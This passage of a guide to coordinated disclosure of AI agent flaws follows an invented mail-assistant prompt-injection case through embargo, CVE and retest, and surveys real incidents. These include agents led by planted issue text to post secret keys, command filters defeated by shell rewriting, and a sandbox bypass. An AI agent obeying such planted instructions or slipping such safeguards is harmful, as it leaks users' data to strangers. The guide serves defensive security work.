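| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 days | No statement |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 days | Statement dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 days | No statement |
| X (Grok) | 8 April | 17 days | No statement |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | Unknown | No entry |

DeepSeek replied that this was a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability", and that it would keep improving its model's protections. It also said that the supposed system prompt in the example was a hallucination, so nothing had leaked.

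The note is a poor record of what the companies fixed. CERT/CC marks DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one jailbreak, although the description lists DeepSeek among the affected services. CERT/CC writes that various vendors provided statements and changed their services, but the only statement shown is DeepSeek's. Some of the other vendors may have acted without saying so or treated the report as out of scope, but a reader can't tell which services became safer.

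A few months earlier, CERT/CC had handled a jailbreak that affected only one company, OpenAI, which did supply a statement. In *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), Cullen, who wrote both notes, recorded that OpenAI thanked the reporter and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust. Users can't tell from that statement whether OpenAI had fixed this particular jailbreak.

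Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson faced a similar problem before chatbots became popular, when they and their colleagues found that unusual characters could mislead software that processes language. Light Blue Touchpaper's *The Dynamics of Industry-wide Disclosure* explains that some of these characters look identical to ordinary letters, while others change the direction of the text. Similar tricks could make source code look harmless to a human reviewer but compile into a program that does something else. Before publishing, the researchers reported the problems to four suppliers of large language-processing systems and 19 suppliers of software development tools.

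Piao and colleagues report that the researchers received little response about the language systems, and that most model providers did not fix the problem at the time. Boucher and Anderson's *Talking Trojan* (2022) examines the source-code disclosure. It compares companies with nonprofits, and vendors that handled the report themselves with vendors that outsourced it. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Talking Trojan* adds that modern supply chains make disclosure harder than with a single vendor. With the language flaw, for example, an application can remove or replace many suspicious characters before the text reaches the model, so a report to the model provider alone would miss the integrators who could do this.

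The results were better for *Whisper Leak* (2025), a side-channel attack that infers information about a private conversation with a model from patterns in the encrypted traffic. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025, working with Microsoft's security team to reach them. OpenAI and xAI had defences in place in August, Mistral in September, and Microsoft in October for models hosted on its Azure cloud. Other providers declined to fix the problem, and several never answered repeated attempts to contact them. The researchers published in November.

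If they had held to 90 days, they would have published in September, before Microsoft's fix. Waiting longer protected Microsoft's customers but left customers of the unresponsive providers uninformed for longer. Microsoft protected customers across the models it hosted with one change, which shows why the company that hosts a model should hear about a flaw even if another company trained it.

### A 90-day timeline for the mail assistant

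Many security researchers give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. According to PortSwigger's *Best practice playbook expanded to include clear comms, safe harbor clauses*, Google's Project Zero is the best-known example, but FIRST, an international association of security response teams, recommends no fixed period in its multi-party guidelines. Ninety days works reasonably well for the mail assistant because it leaves time to retrain the model and then move products to the new version. This timeline assumes that both companies cooperate, and all its details are invented.

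| Day | Date | What happens | Who knows the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 November 2026 | The tester sends both reports and proposes publishing on 25 February | Tester, integrator, provider |
| 3 | 30 November | Both companies accept the date, and the integrator lets the tester name its product to the provider | No change |
| 7 | 4 December | The integrator switches on confirmation for new recipients by default | No change; customers know about the setting |
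| 14 | 11 December | The provider contacts other integrators whose products may be at risk | Also the integrators that accept the embargo |
| 45 | 11 January 2027 | The provider releases a more resistant model and gives a retirement date for the old one | No change |
| 60 | 26 January | The integrator has moved to the new model or gives a date for doing so | No change |
| 83 | 18 February | The tester sends everyone the planned publication | No change |
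| 90 | 25 February | The tester publishes without the hidden text | Everyone, except for the hidden text |

The integrator should release the confirmation step without waiting for the provider to be ready. It can include a note explaining that the assistant now asks before mailing a new address because messages from strangers can mislead it. The note reveals little that isn't already widely known. The hidden text and the name of the model would be much more useful to an attacker, so both companies should keep those private.

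The parties should also revisit the date on day 45. If the integrators have moved to the new model by day 60, another month of silence doesn't protect anyone. If one large integrator needs an extra week to finish testing, a short extension is reasonable. CERT/CC suggests considering whether a vendor has cooperated so far and has a good reason for the delay.

### What can go wrong

**The integrator stays on the old model.** Integrators often stay on one model version because a new one might break their product. The mail assistant's maker might do this and rely on the confirmation step alone. The dialog appeared in 23 of the tester's 40 runs, or about 58 times in 100 attacks. If busy accountants approved one in ten of those requests, about six attacks in 100 would still succeed. If the new model reduced the attempts to ten in 100, only one would succeed at the same approval rate. The new model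 would also help with harms that the dialog can't stop, such as leaving an urgent deadline out of a summary.

The integrator needs to know that the new version contains a security improvement, or it has little reason to hurry. The provider can tell the integrator this privately on day 45 and set a retirement date for the old version. The tester should ask both companies which version the product uses, since a provider's announcement shows only that the new version is available.

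**One party publishes early.** The integrator can fairly argue that its customers shouldn't have to wait for a full explanation because the provider is slower. CERT/CC's *Response Pacing and Synchronization* raises the equally fair objection that early publication puts the slower vendor's customers at risk, and concludes that there is no single right answer. It adds that vendors will probably have to work together again, and that a company that repeatedly publishes early is likely to be left out next time.

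Leaks also happen by accident. For example, an engineer at the provider could mention the mail assistant in the new model's release notes. After a leak, the embargo has served its purpose, and CERT/CC advises everyone to publish any useful advice they have, even if the fix isn't finished. The parties should therefore write a short emergency notice in the first week. It could tell customers to switch on confirmation or, if the product has no such setting, to stop the agent from sending mail. CERT/CC advises against punishing a suspected leaker.

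**Developers of other affected products are never told about the problem.** The provider of a hosted model can look for these products because its customers' requests usually describe the agent's tools. If its privacy terms allow, the provider could search for customers whose agents can both read and send messages. This would miss some affected products and include some safe ones, but it is better than warning nobody or sending a confidential report to every customer.

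A provider can't do this for an open-weight model that anyone can download. CERT/CC recommends shorter embargoes when many users may depend on unknown downstream vendors, because publication is one of the few ways to reach those vendors. If Model A were open-weight, the tester should therefore consider publishing general advice soon after day 7.

### Getting reports to the right company

Reports often go no further than the first recipient. Longpre and colleagues found that eight of the 12 reporting systems they compared coordinate with other organisations in some way, but that recipients don't pass reports on by default. The person who found the flaw usually has to contact every affected company, and FLARE-AI is meant to reduce that work.

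In a separate 2025 proposal, Longpre and others suggested tagged subscriptions, in which organisations would receive reports carrying the labels they sign up for. An integrator could subscribe to its model's name, for example, and learn of a new failure even if neither the tester nor the provider knew its product existed. The labels would have to be quite specific, because a feed of every flaw in a popular model might be too long to read. A label such as "Model A, reads outside messages, can send" would pick out the products most like the mail assistant. Controlling access is harder, because an attacker could set up a company and subscribe. During an embargo, the coordinator might share the attack itself only with companies it has checked, and send other subscribers just the affected capability and a recommended setting.

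Piao and colleagues advise integrators to forward reports of model flaws to their model provider or to name that provider. Neither option requires a new institution. Forwarding keeps the product's private prompts and logs between two companies that already have a contract, and it lets the integrator add details that an outsider can't see. But the tester may never learn whether the report arrived, and a small integrator may have no contact at the provider beyond ordinary customer support.

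If an integrator names its model provider, the tester can run a minimal loop with the right model and report the result to the provider directly. Some integrators will resist this for commercial reasons, as Cursor's silence about Kimi suggests, but they could still forward reports and give the tester the date and the provider's case number. Doing both would be best, because a public model name would help testers with future findings as well as the one being forwarded.

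CERT/CC gives vendors similar advice about reports that fall outside their programme. If the flaw is in someone else's component, the vendor can redirect the reporter or contact the component's maker itself. If the vendor can fix the problem, it should do so regardless of scope. Following this advice, the maker of a mail assistant would add the confirmation step and report the model's part of the problem to the model provider, even if its bounty programme excluded prompt injection.

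### Legal duties in the EU

From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will legally require some of this forwarding. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product must report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and must deal with the vulnerability in its own product. If the manufacturer has written a fix for the component, it must share the relevant code or documentation.

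It isn't clear whether a remotely hosted model counts as a component. The Act defines a component as software or hardware "intended for integration into an electronic information system". An open-weight model shipped inside a product seems to fit, and so does a connector. Providers also sell hosted models for use in other companies' products, but those products contain no copy of the model and only send requests to the provider's servers.

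The Act has a separate category for remote data processing that a product needs to work, where the manufacturer designed the software or had it developed under its responsibility. A general model that another company built for thousands of customers doesn't fit that description well. The product itself may also fall outside the Act if it is a web service with no installed software. An integrator that wants to be safe can forward the report anyway, which takes very little effort.

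Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has separately required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and a national response team. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available. They must also inform affected users.

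A tester's demonstration with an invented tax return doesn't trigger this duty, because the Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw. But the integrator might check its logs on day 20 and find that a stranger has taken a real client's document. If the Act covers its product, the 24-hour period starts then, regardless of the publication date the parties agreed on. Their agreement should therefore allow any reports the law requires.

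The EU's AI Act focuses on harm that has already happened. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). An ordinary mail assistant probably isn't a high-risk system.

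The provider may have its own legal duty to report. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A real leak of tax returns might qualify if it breached rules that protect fundamental rights, such as data protection. These reports go to authorities, so they don't replace a warning to other integrators.

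### Whether embargoes still work

An embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the flaw in the meantime. In April 2026, open-source maintainers on oss-security, a public mailing list about software vulnerabilities, began debating whether that was still realistic. In the thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Jeremy Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, described a flood of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone else could find the same flaws just as easily, and to stop handling them in secret.

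Clemens Lang, another maintainer, reported that independent groups were finding the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), who helps maintain the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau (2026), another kernel developer, argued that embargoes now harm security because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He didn't think secrecy was safer when a powerful model had found the flaw, since a determined attacker could find it by running a small model several times.

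Private handling had also become less reliable. Stanley said that the number of reports was causing accidental leaks, and that maintainers were using public AI services to help with flaws that were supposed to be secret. Making reports public immediately would let more people help with the fixes.

Greg Dahlman (2026) disagreed. He distinguished flaws that a small model can find on a home computer from those that take tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to discover. He also argued that finding flaws had become faster than fixing them, and that dropping the embargo would create more emergencies and slow maintainers down without producing fixes any sooner. ROI AI (2026), writing from a company sales address, similarly argued that immediate publication puts pressure on maintainers and helps attackers.

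Stanley eventually decided to use embargoes only when necessary. The Linux kernel project went further. Joshua Peisach (2026) quoted a message in which Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, proposed treating every security bug found by AI as public. According to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*, the documentation for Linux 7.1 now applies this to AI-assisted reports because several researchers tend to find the same flaws at once. For bugs that are still secret, the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page allows up to seven days before a finished fix is released, or 14 in exceptional cases. Alan Coopersmith (2026) pointed to similar views among the maintainers of major DNS servers, which translate website names into network addresses.

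*LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure*, an article from the Linux news site LWN, suggests that coordinated disclosure may disappear. Melissa Hathaway instead calls for more coordination, in an abstract that Schneier (2026) posted in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*. She wants a national and international effort to speed up fixes, involving governments, software vendors and infrastructure operators.

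The maintainers' evidence is strongest for open-source software, where anyone can have a model search the code for bugs. The mail assistant's code is private, but an attacker doesn't need it, because they can open an account, send themselves messages and have another AI agent try thousands of wordings. Nobody seems to have measured how often independent testers find the same agent failure within 90 days, so it would be unwise to count on the failure staying secret that long.

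Quiet fixes are a poor alternative. Tarreau removes unnecessary details from the public notes on his fixes, but Yves-Alexis Perez replied that people who build on the software then miss important security changes. Integrators have the same problem when a provider improves a model without mentioning security. Kroah-Hartman hoped that reports under the Cyber Resilience Act would eventually give downstream users a feed of security fixes. But the act's Article 14 covers only exploited flaws and severe incidents, and those reports go to authorities first, so integrators still need the provider to tell them about fixes.

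For the mail assistant, the two fixes justify different amounts of secrecy. The integrator needs only a week, close to what the Linux kernel's security team allows. After day 7, the integrator and the provider can publicly advise anyone whose agent reads strangers' mail to require approval before the agent writes to a new address. They can keep the hidden text and the test results private while the provider trains its model. If a second tester reports the same failure on day 20, the parties should publish earlier than planned. If anyone sees a real attack, they should end the embargo that day.

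## Publishing the finding and checking the fix

When the embargo on the mail assistant finding ends, the tester still has to tell customers what went wrong and check that both companies' fixes work. For ordinary software, customers learn about a flaw mainly through a CVE and an advisory. These could also cover many agent failures, but vendors don't always issue them, and some failures don't fit the format.

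### What customers learn from a CVE and an advisory

Gemini CLI is a Google coding agent that projects can run through GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a stranger posting an issue. Until April 2026, the agent had two weaknesses when it ran unattended. It trusted the settings files in whatever folder it was working on, even if a stranger had supplied them. In one mode, it also ignored the details of a project's list of permitted commands, so allowing one harmless command in effect allowed every command.

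Google released a patch and an advisory on 24 April, eight days after Pillar Security first reported the flaw, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*. In the advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and listed the affected versions, mostly those before 0.39.1. It also told users that, as well as updating, they had to review their workflows and decide whether the agent was handling material from strangers.

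The CVE record lists the affected versions in a fixed format, so a company's scanner can check them against the company's installed software. In this case the record, Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), was published on 24 June, two months after the advisory. Its description mentions the settings files but not the ignored list of commands. A team that read only the record would not have learned that attackers could also get in by planting text in an issue.

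A CVE number may also come with less information than it used to. NIST adds details such as severity scores to CVE records. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, NIST announced in April 2026 that it would add these details only for priority cases, such as flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software that the US government uses. A tester should therefore ask the vendor to include the severity and the affected versions in the record itself.

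### Failures that a version number can't describe

Customers of a hosted service have no version to check. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract private company data without the user doing anything. Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), a copy of the flaw's CVE record, has a dash in place of the version number. It gives the dates Microsoft reserved and published the CVE number, but not the period when Copilot was vulnerable. A customer searching old logs for signs of theft would need that period more than anything the record does include.

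Partial fixes are hard to record too, because a CVE record marks each version as either affected or unaffected. A model that follows planted instructions in 4% of runs instead of 55% is much safer, but neither label fits it. The user's settings can matter as much as the version. A project could install the patched Gemini CLI, then mark a stranger's files as trusted to get its old workflow running again. It would still be exposed, but its scanner would report no problem.

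Many products can share the same weakness. The security company Adversa AI examined 11 open-source agents and found that attackers could get past the command filters in ten of them, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026). The filters read a command as plain text, but the shell, the program that runs commands, can rewrite that text into something destructive. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports another shared flaw, in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI, that let a repository's owner replace a plugin with malicious code even after a user had pinned the plugin to one version. Each product has its own code and needs its own fix, so each would normally need its own CVE, as OX's findings did. Someone who looks up one product may therefore never learn that its competitors have the same flaw.

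### Three bounties and no advisory

In October 2025, security researcher Aonan Guan reported a flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that runs in GitHub Actions and checks proposed code changes for security problems. The tool copied the title of each proposed change straight into Claude's prompt and let Claude run commands on a machine that held the project's secret keys. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) explains that an outsider could write a title that made Claude collect the keys and post them publicly in its review.

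Guan and researchers from Johns Hopkins University then got similar results from two other agents. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment. GitHub had made its Copilot agent harder to attack by adding a filter to hide secrets from the agent's commands, a scanner to catch secrets before upload, and a network firewall, but Guan got past all three. Someone at the project had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot, but that person saw only a harmless request because GitHub's website didn't display the planted text.

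Not every project was at risk, because GitHub Actions by default withholds secrets from jobs that start when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the repository. Some projects override this default, but Guan doesn't estimate how many.

| Company | Response to the report | Change | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked whether the attack could steal keys, then rated it 9.4 out of 10 | Blocked one command; added a warning to the documentation | $100 |
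| Google | Accepted it | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Closed it as a known issue that it could not reproduce, then reopened it | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

Guan gives the amount of Google's payment, which news coverage described as undisclosed. GitHub reopened his report after he used the product's own code to show that the product contained a filter meant to stop this kind of theft. Citing such evidence is a good way to answer a refusal. GitHub still called the problem an "architectural limitation" when it paid him.

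When Lyons (2026) reported the story in April in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, none of the three companies had assigned a CVE or published an advisory, and none answered her questions. Guan told her he was certain some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Projects pin a version so that an update can't unexpectedly break their jobs, but this also stops them from receiving fixes automatically. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that these projects' scanners won't flag the problem without a CVE.

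Anthropic's documentation now warns that the tool "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that people should use it only on changes they trust. Someone installing the tool today may well read that, but someone who installed it a year ago has little reason to go back to the page. An advisory would have been a much better way to reach those earlier users.

The fixes were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek (*Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*) that Google's extra instructions left the agent with the same tools. Anthropic had blocked one command, but Guan pointed out that another common command reveals the same information. He had not tried a complete attack on the repaired version. He recommends giving an agent only the tools its job requires, which would remove the need to guess every dangerous command.

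Google's April advisory, published nine days after Guan's account, covers the same product but credits other researchers and describes different weaknesses, so it shouldn't count as a late notice of his finding. Anthropic later assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a related flaw, after releasing several patches. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports that the company Novee used a planted GitHub issue to take over Claude Code in Anthropic's own repository. None of the three companies appears to have since issued a CVE for what Guan reported.

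### Why EchoLeak got a CVE

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers in May 2025. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that customers had nothing to install and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711 in June anyway. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* shows the record with the tag "exclusively-hosted-service", which the CVE system provides for software that customers never install.

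Microsoft continued this practice in May 2026, when it published three more CVEs for Copilot products, none of which required customers to act, according to VPNCentral's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaws That Could Expose Sensitive Data*. In another 2026 record, *CVE-2026-42824*, Microsoft explains that it had already fully mitigated the flaw and that the purpose of the CVE "is to provide further transparency".

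Severity doesn't explain why Guan's findings were treated differently, since Anthropic rated his attack 9.4 and EchoLeak was rated 9.3. Nor does usefulness to customers, since people running Anthropic's tool could have acted on a CVE and Copilot's customers could not. Ownership doesn't explain it either, because Microsoft owns GitHub.

Company policy is a more likely explanation. Microsoft generally assigns CVEs to significant flaws in its cloud services, so its staff didn't need to decide from scratch whether an AI flaw deserved one. How each vendor described the cause probably mattered too. Microsoft treated EchoLeak as a defect it had repaired, whereas GitHub called Guan's finding a design limitation and Anthropic said its tool wasn't built to resist prompt injection.

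Anthropic doesn't object to CVEs for agents. AKAOMA's *anthropic CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* counted 27 CVEs for the company's products by 12 May 2026. One, described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), covers a flaw that let Claude Code write files outside its permitted folder without asking the user. This is a conventional bug in the scaffold, in which the software broke a clear rule.

This may explain the vendors' choices but doesn't justify them. GitHub built a filter to keep secrets from Copilot's commands, and it failed. Anthropic changed its tool's code in response to Guan, so it could have listed the earlier versions as affected. It could also have explained in the record that the fix was partial and that users should restrict the tool to trusted changes.

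### Asking for a CVE

CVE numbering authorities assign CVE numbers, usually for their own products. Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026, according to *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026). If the vendor is an authority, the tester asks it for a number first. If it declines, an authority of last resort can still assign one. If the vendor isn't an authority, the request goes to MITRE, the non-profit that helps run the CVE system. MITRE prefers the vendor to make the request, but will accept one from the person who found the flaw if the vendor is unwilling or unreachable.

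The CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0* forbid numbering authorities to decide whether to assign a CVE ID on the type of technology alone, so a vendor can't refuse one simply because the product is an AI system or a cloud service. The finding still has to meet the definition of a vulnerability. The mail assistant's failure probably does, since a stranger can use it to obtain confidential documents. The model provider's part of the failure fits the definition less well, and the tester would do better to ask the provider to send its customers a notice with the attack's success rates before and after retraining.

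The tester should also check which product the CVE names. In late 2025, Anthropic fixed a flaw in Claude Code's network sandbox that caused a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic to allow all of it. The CVE named a software library inside Claude Code. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports Guan's complaint that most users had never heard of the library and that Anthropic gave Claude Code's users no warning. He later found another way around the sandbox, for which Anthropic assigned no CVE. Anthropic said its own team had found and fixed that flaw before he reported it. That may justify not paying him, but customers who had been running the older version still needed to know about the flaw.

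A CVE for the mail failure should name the mail assistant, because the accounting firm may not know that Model A exists.

### Whether to report each injection privately

The security researcher Michael Bargury thinks private reporting is the wrong response to most prompt injections. He argued in mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (April 2025) that blocking one prompt barely protects anyone because another will surface, often on the same day. Customers relax when the vendor announces a fix, although an attacker who takes control of the agent can still do anything the agent can do. Bargury thinks this risk comes with a powerful agent, that vendors choose how much of it to accept, and that customers need public demonstrations to judge that choice.

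He would treat prompt injections like malware. Nobody reports every new virus privately to Microsoft or Apple, and security companies share what they find as quickly as possible so others can block it.

Guan's experience supports Bargury's point about false assurance, since Anthropic blocked one command and left the agent able to run others. But the malware comparison has a serious weakness. As Bargury notes, researchers usually publish the malware's hash, a short fingerprint that lets defenders recognise the file but can't be used to infect anyone. A planted instruction has no equivalent, because changing a single word changes its hash, and publishing the instruction itself gives attackers something they can paste into an email. The instruction may also work on products the researcher never tested, as the attacks in Dziemian and colleagues' competition often did.

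The usual reply to Bargury is that early publication exposes users. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that any public discussion of a vulnerability may help an attacker, but says the benefits outweigh the risk. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what users gain from it. The mail assistant's users gain a confirmation step within a week, and Gemini CLI's users got a patch in eight days. Waits can often be short. In November 2026, Anthropic cut its own disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

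Bargury's position is also less extreme than his title suggests. He supports private disclosure when a vendor can fix the flaw, and he wants reports to address an agent's architecture rather than a particular prompt. Most of the disagreement disappears once testers know which kind of finding they have.

| Finding | When to publish | What to publish |
|---|---|---|
| A new wording misleads the model, but adds nothing to a risk that is already public | Straight away | The harm and success rate; send the wording only to the provider |
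| The product lacks a control that would stop the harm | When the control is in place, or when the embargo ends | The missing control, the dates of exposure and what customers should check |
| The vendor blocked one route, but others still work | After a short wait for a broader fix | What the vendor fixed and what remains |
| The vendor understands the harm and has accepted the risk | On the planned date | The risk and how customers can reduce it |

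Bargury's argument is strongest for a new wording of a known problem, where a private report does almost nothing for customers, and weakest for a missing control. For example, the mail assistant's customers would have been worse off if the tester had published on day 0, and the demonstration would have been just as informative on day 7.

### Retesting the fix

The tester should retest before publishing, so that customers learn how well the fix works. On the mail assistant's timeline, the best time is between day 60, when the product moves to the new model, and day 83, when everyone receives the planned publication. The first step is to rerun the original case with nothing changed except the fixes.

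The tester should also try variants of the attack, because the provider may have trained the model on the exact text in the report. The tester should test the new model with different wordings, hide the text in different places, such as an attachment, and look for ways around the control. For example, the mail assistant asks before it writes to a new address, but the stranger's address is no longer new if the employee has already answered one harmless message from it.

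These retest results are invented, like the earlier ones.

| Test | Before the fixes | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, full product | 24 of 40 sent | 0 of 40 sent |
| Original text, minimal loop | 22 of 40 attempted | 4 of 100 attempted |
| New wordings, minimal loop | Not tested | 21 of 100 attempted |
| New wordings, full product, stranger already known | Not tested | 8 of 40 sent |

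A tester who stopped after the original case would report a near-perfect result. The provider has met the target of five attempts in 100 on the tester's script, but the model still follows new wordings about a fifth of the time. The last row is a new finding, which the tester should report to the integrator under its own embargo and leave out of the February publication. The integrator could ask for confirmation whenever an attachment goes to someone outside the firm, whether or not the address is new.

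The tester should then try other products that use the same model, as long as their disclosure policies permit testing. The tester should also try other products from the same vendor, because companies tend to repeat a design. After Guan's report on one of Anthropic's GitHub tools, Microsoft found that another, the Claude Code GitHub Action, could also expose secrets when it handled untrusted material. In 2026, Levi's *GitLost* described how a planted issue could extract data from private repositories through GitHub's newer Agentic Workflows, much as Invariant Labs had done through GitHub's MCP server a year earlier.

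Someone has to repeat the tests after each model update, since further training can weaken an earlier improvement. Changes to the product's prompts, tools or permissions are also good reasons to rerun them. An outside tester is unlikely to keep this up for years, so the best solution is to give the script to the integrator and the provider, who can run it before every release. The tester can then ask for the counts and check them occasionally.

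### How many clean runs are enough

Forty runs without a failure are good evidence that a 60% failure rate has fallen, but the failure could still occur, since the 95% confidence interval for the new rate extends up to about 9%.

To put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the tester needs enough clean runs that a 1% failure rate would produce such a result at most 5% of the time:

0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05

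The smallest *n* that works is 299, as in the earlier calculation for repeated attacks, so 300 clean runs are enough. This calculation sets only an upper limit on the rate, so it puts the whole 5% chance of error on that side. The 9% figure comes from a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% at each end and is therefore a little wider. The table gives both.

| Runs without a failure | One-sided 95% limit | Top of two-sided 95% interval |
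|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 17% |
| 40 | 7% | 9% |
| 100 | 3% | 4% |
| 300 | Just under 1% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Dividing three by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of the one-sided limit, but only if there are no failures. With one failure in 300 runs, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and the tester would have needed 473 runs with only that one failure to bring the limit below 1%.

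The limit also applies only to what the tester ran. If the 300 clean runs cover ten wordings, with 30 runs each, the average success rate across the ten is probably below 1%. But any single wording could still succeed almost 10% of the time, and an attacker would choose the best one. No number of runs with a fixed set of wordings can rule out a more successful wording outside that set. The Next Web cites an analysis of 78 studies in which attacks that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time.

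The integrator can use 40 runs as a routine check after small updates and save the 300-run test for a new model or a public claim that failures are below 1%. If an update pushed the failure rate back up to 10%, 40 runs would have a 98.5% chance of catching at least one failure.

### What to tell the mail assistant's customers

The integrator's advisory should be short enough for an office manager to read. This example uses the invented results and leaves out the unfixed finding about known addresses:

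> Our mail assistant could have sent your private documents to strangers if "Confirm new recipients" was switched off on your account at any time between 2 June and 4 December 2026. The assistant runs on our servers, so you have no version to check. A stranger could send you an email with hidden instructions, and when you asked for a summary of your mail, the assistant could send them one of your documents without asking you. We switched on confirmation for all accounts on 4 December, and on 26 January we moved to a model that follows hidden instructions less often. In tests without our product's protections, the new model still tried to send a document in 4 of 100 runs with the original instructions and 21 of 100 with new ones, so we recommend reading each confirmation before you approve it. We also recommend searching the mail sent between 2 June and 4 December for recipients you don't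 recognise, and contacting us if you find any. For stronger protection, you can allow the assistant to write only to approved addresses.

The advice about approved addresses also protects customers from the flaw the integrator hasn't fixed yet, without revealing that flaw to attackers. If a later update makes the failure more common again, the integrator should correct the counts in this notice and tell customers directly, since few will reread an old notice.
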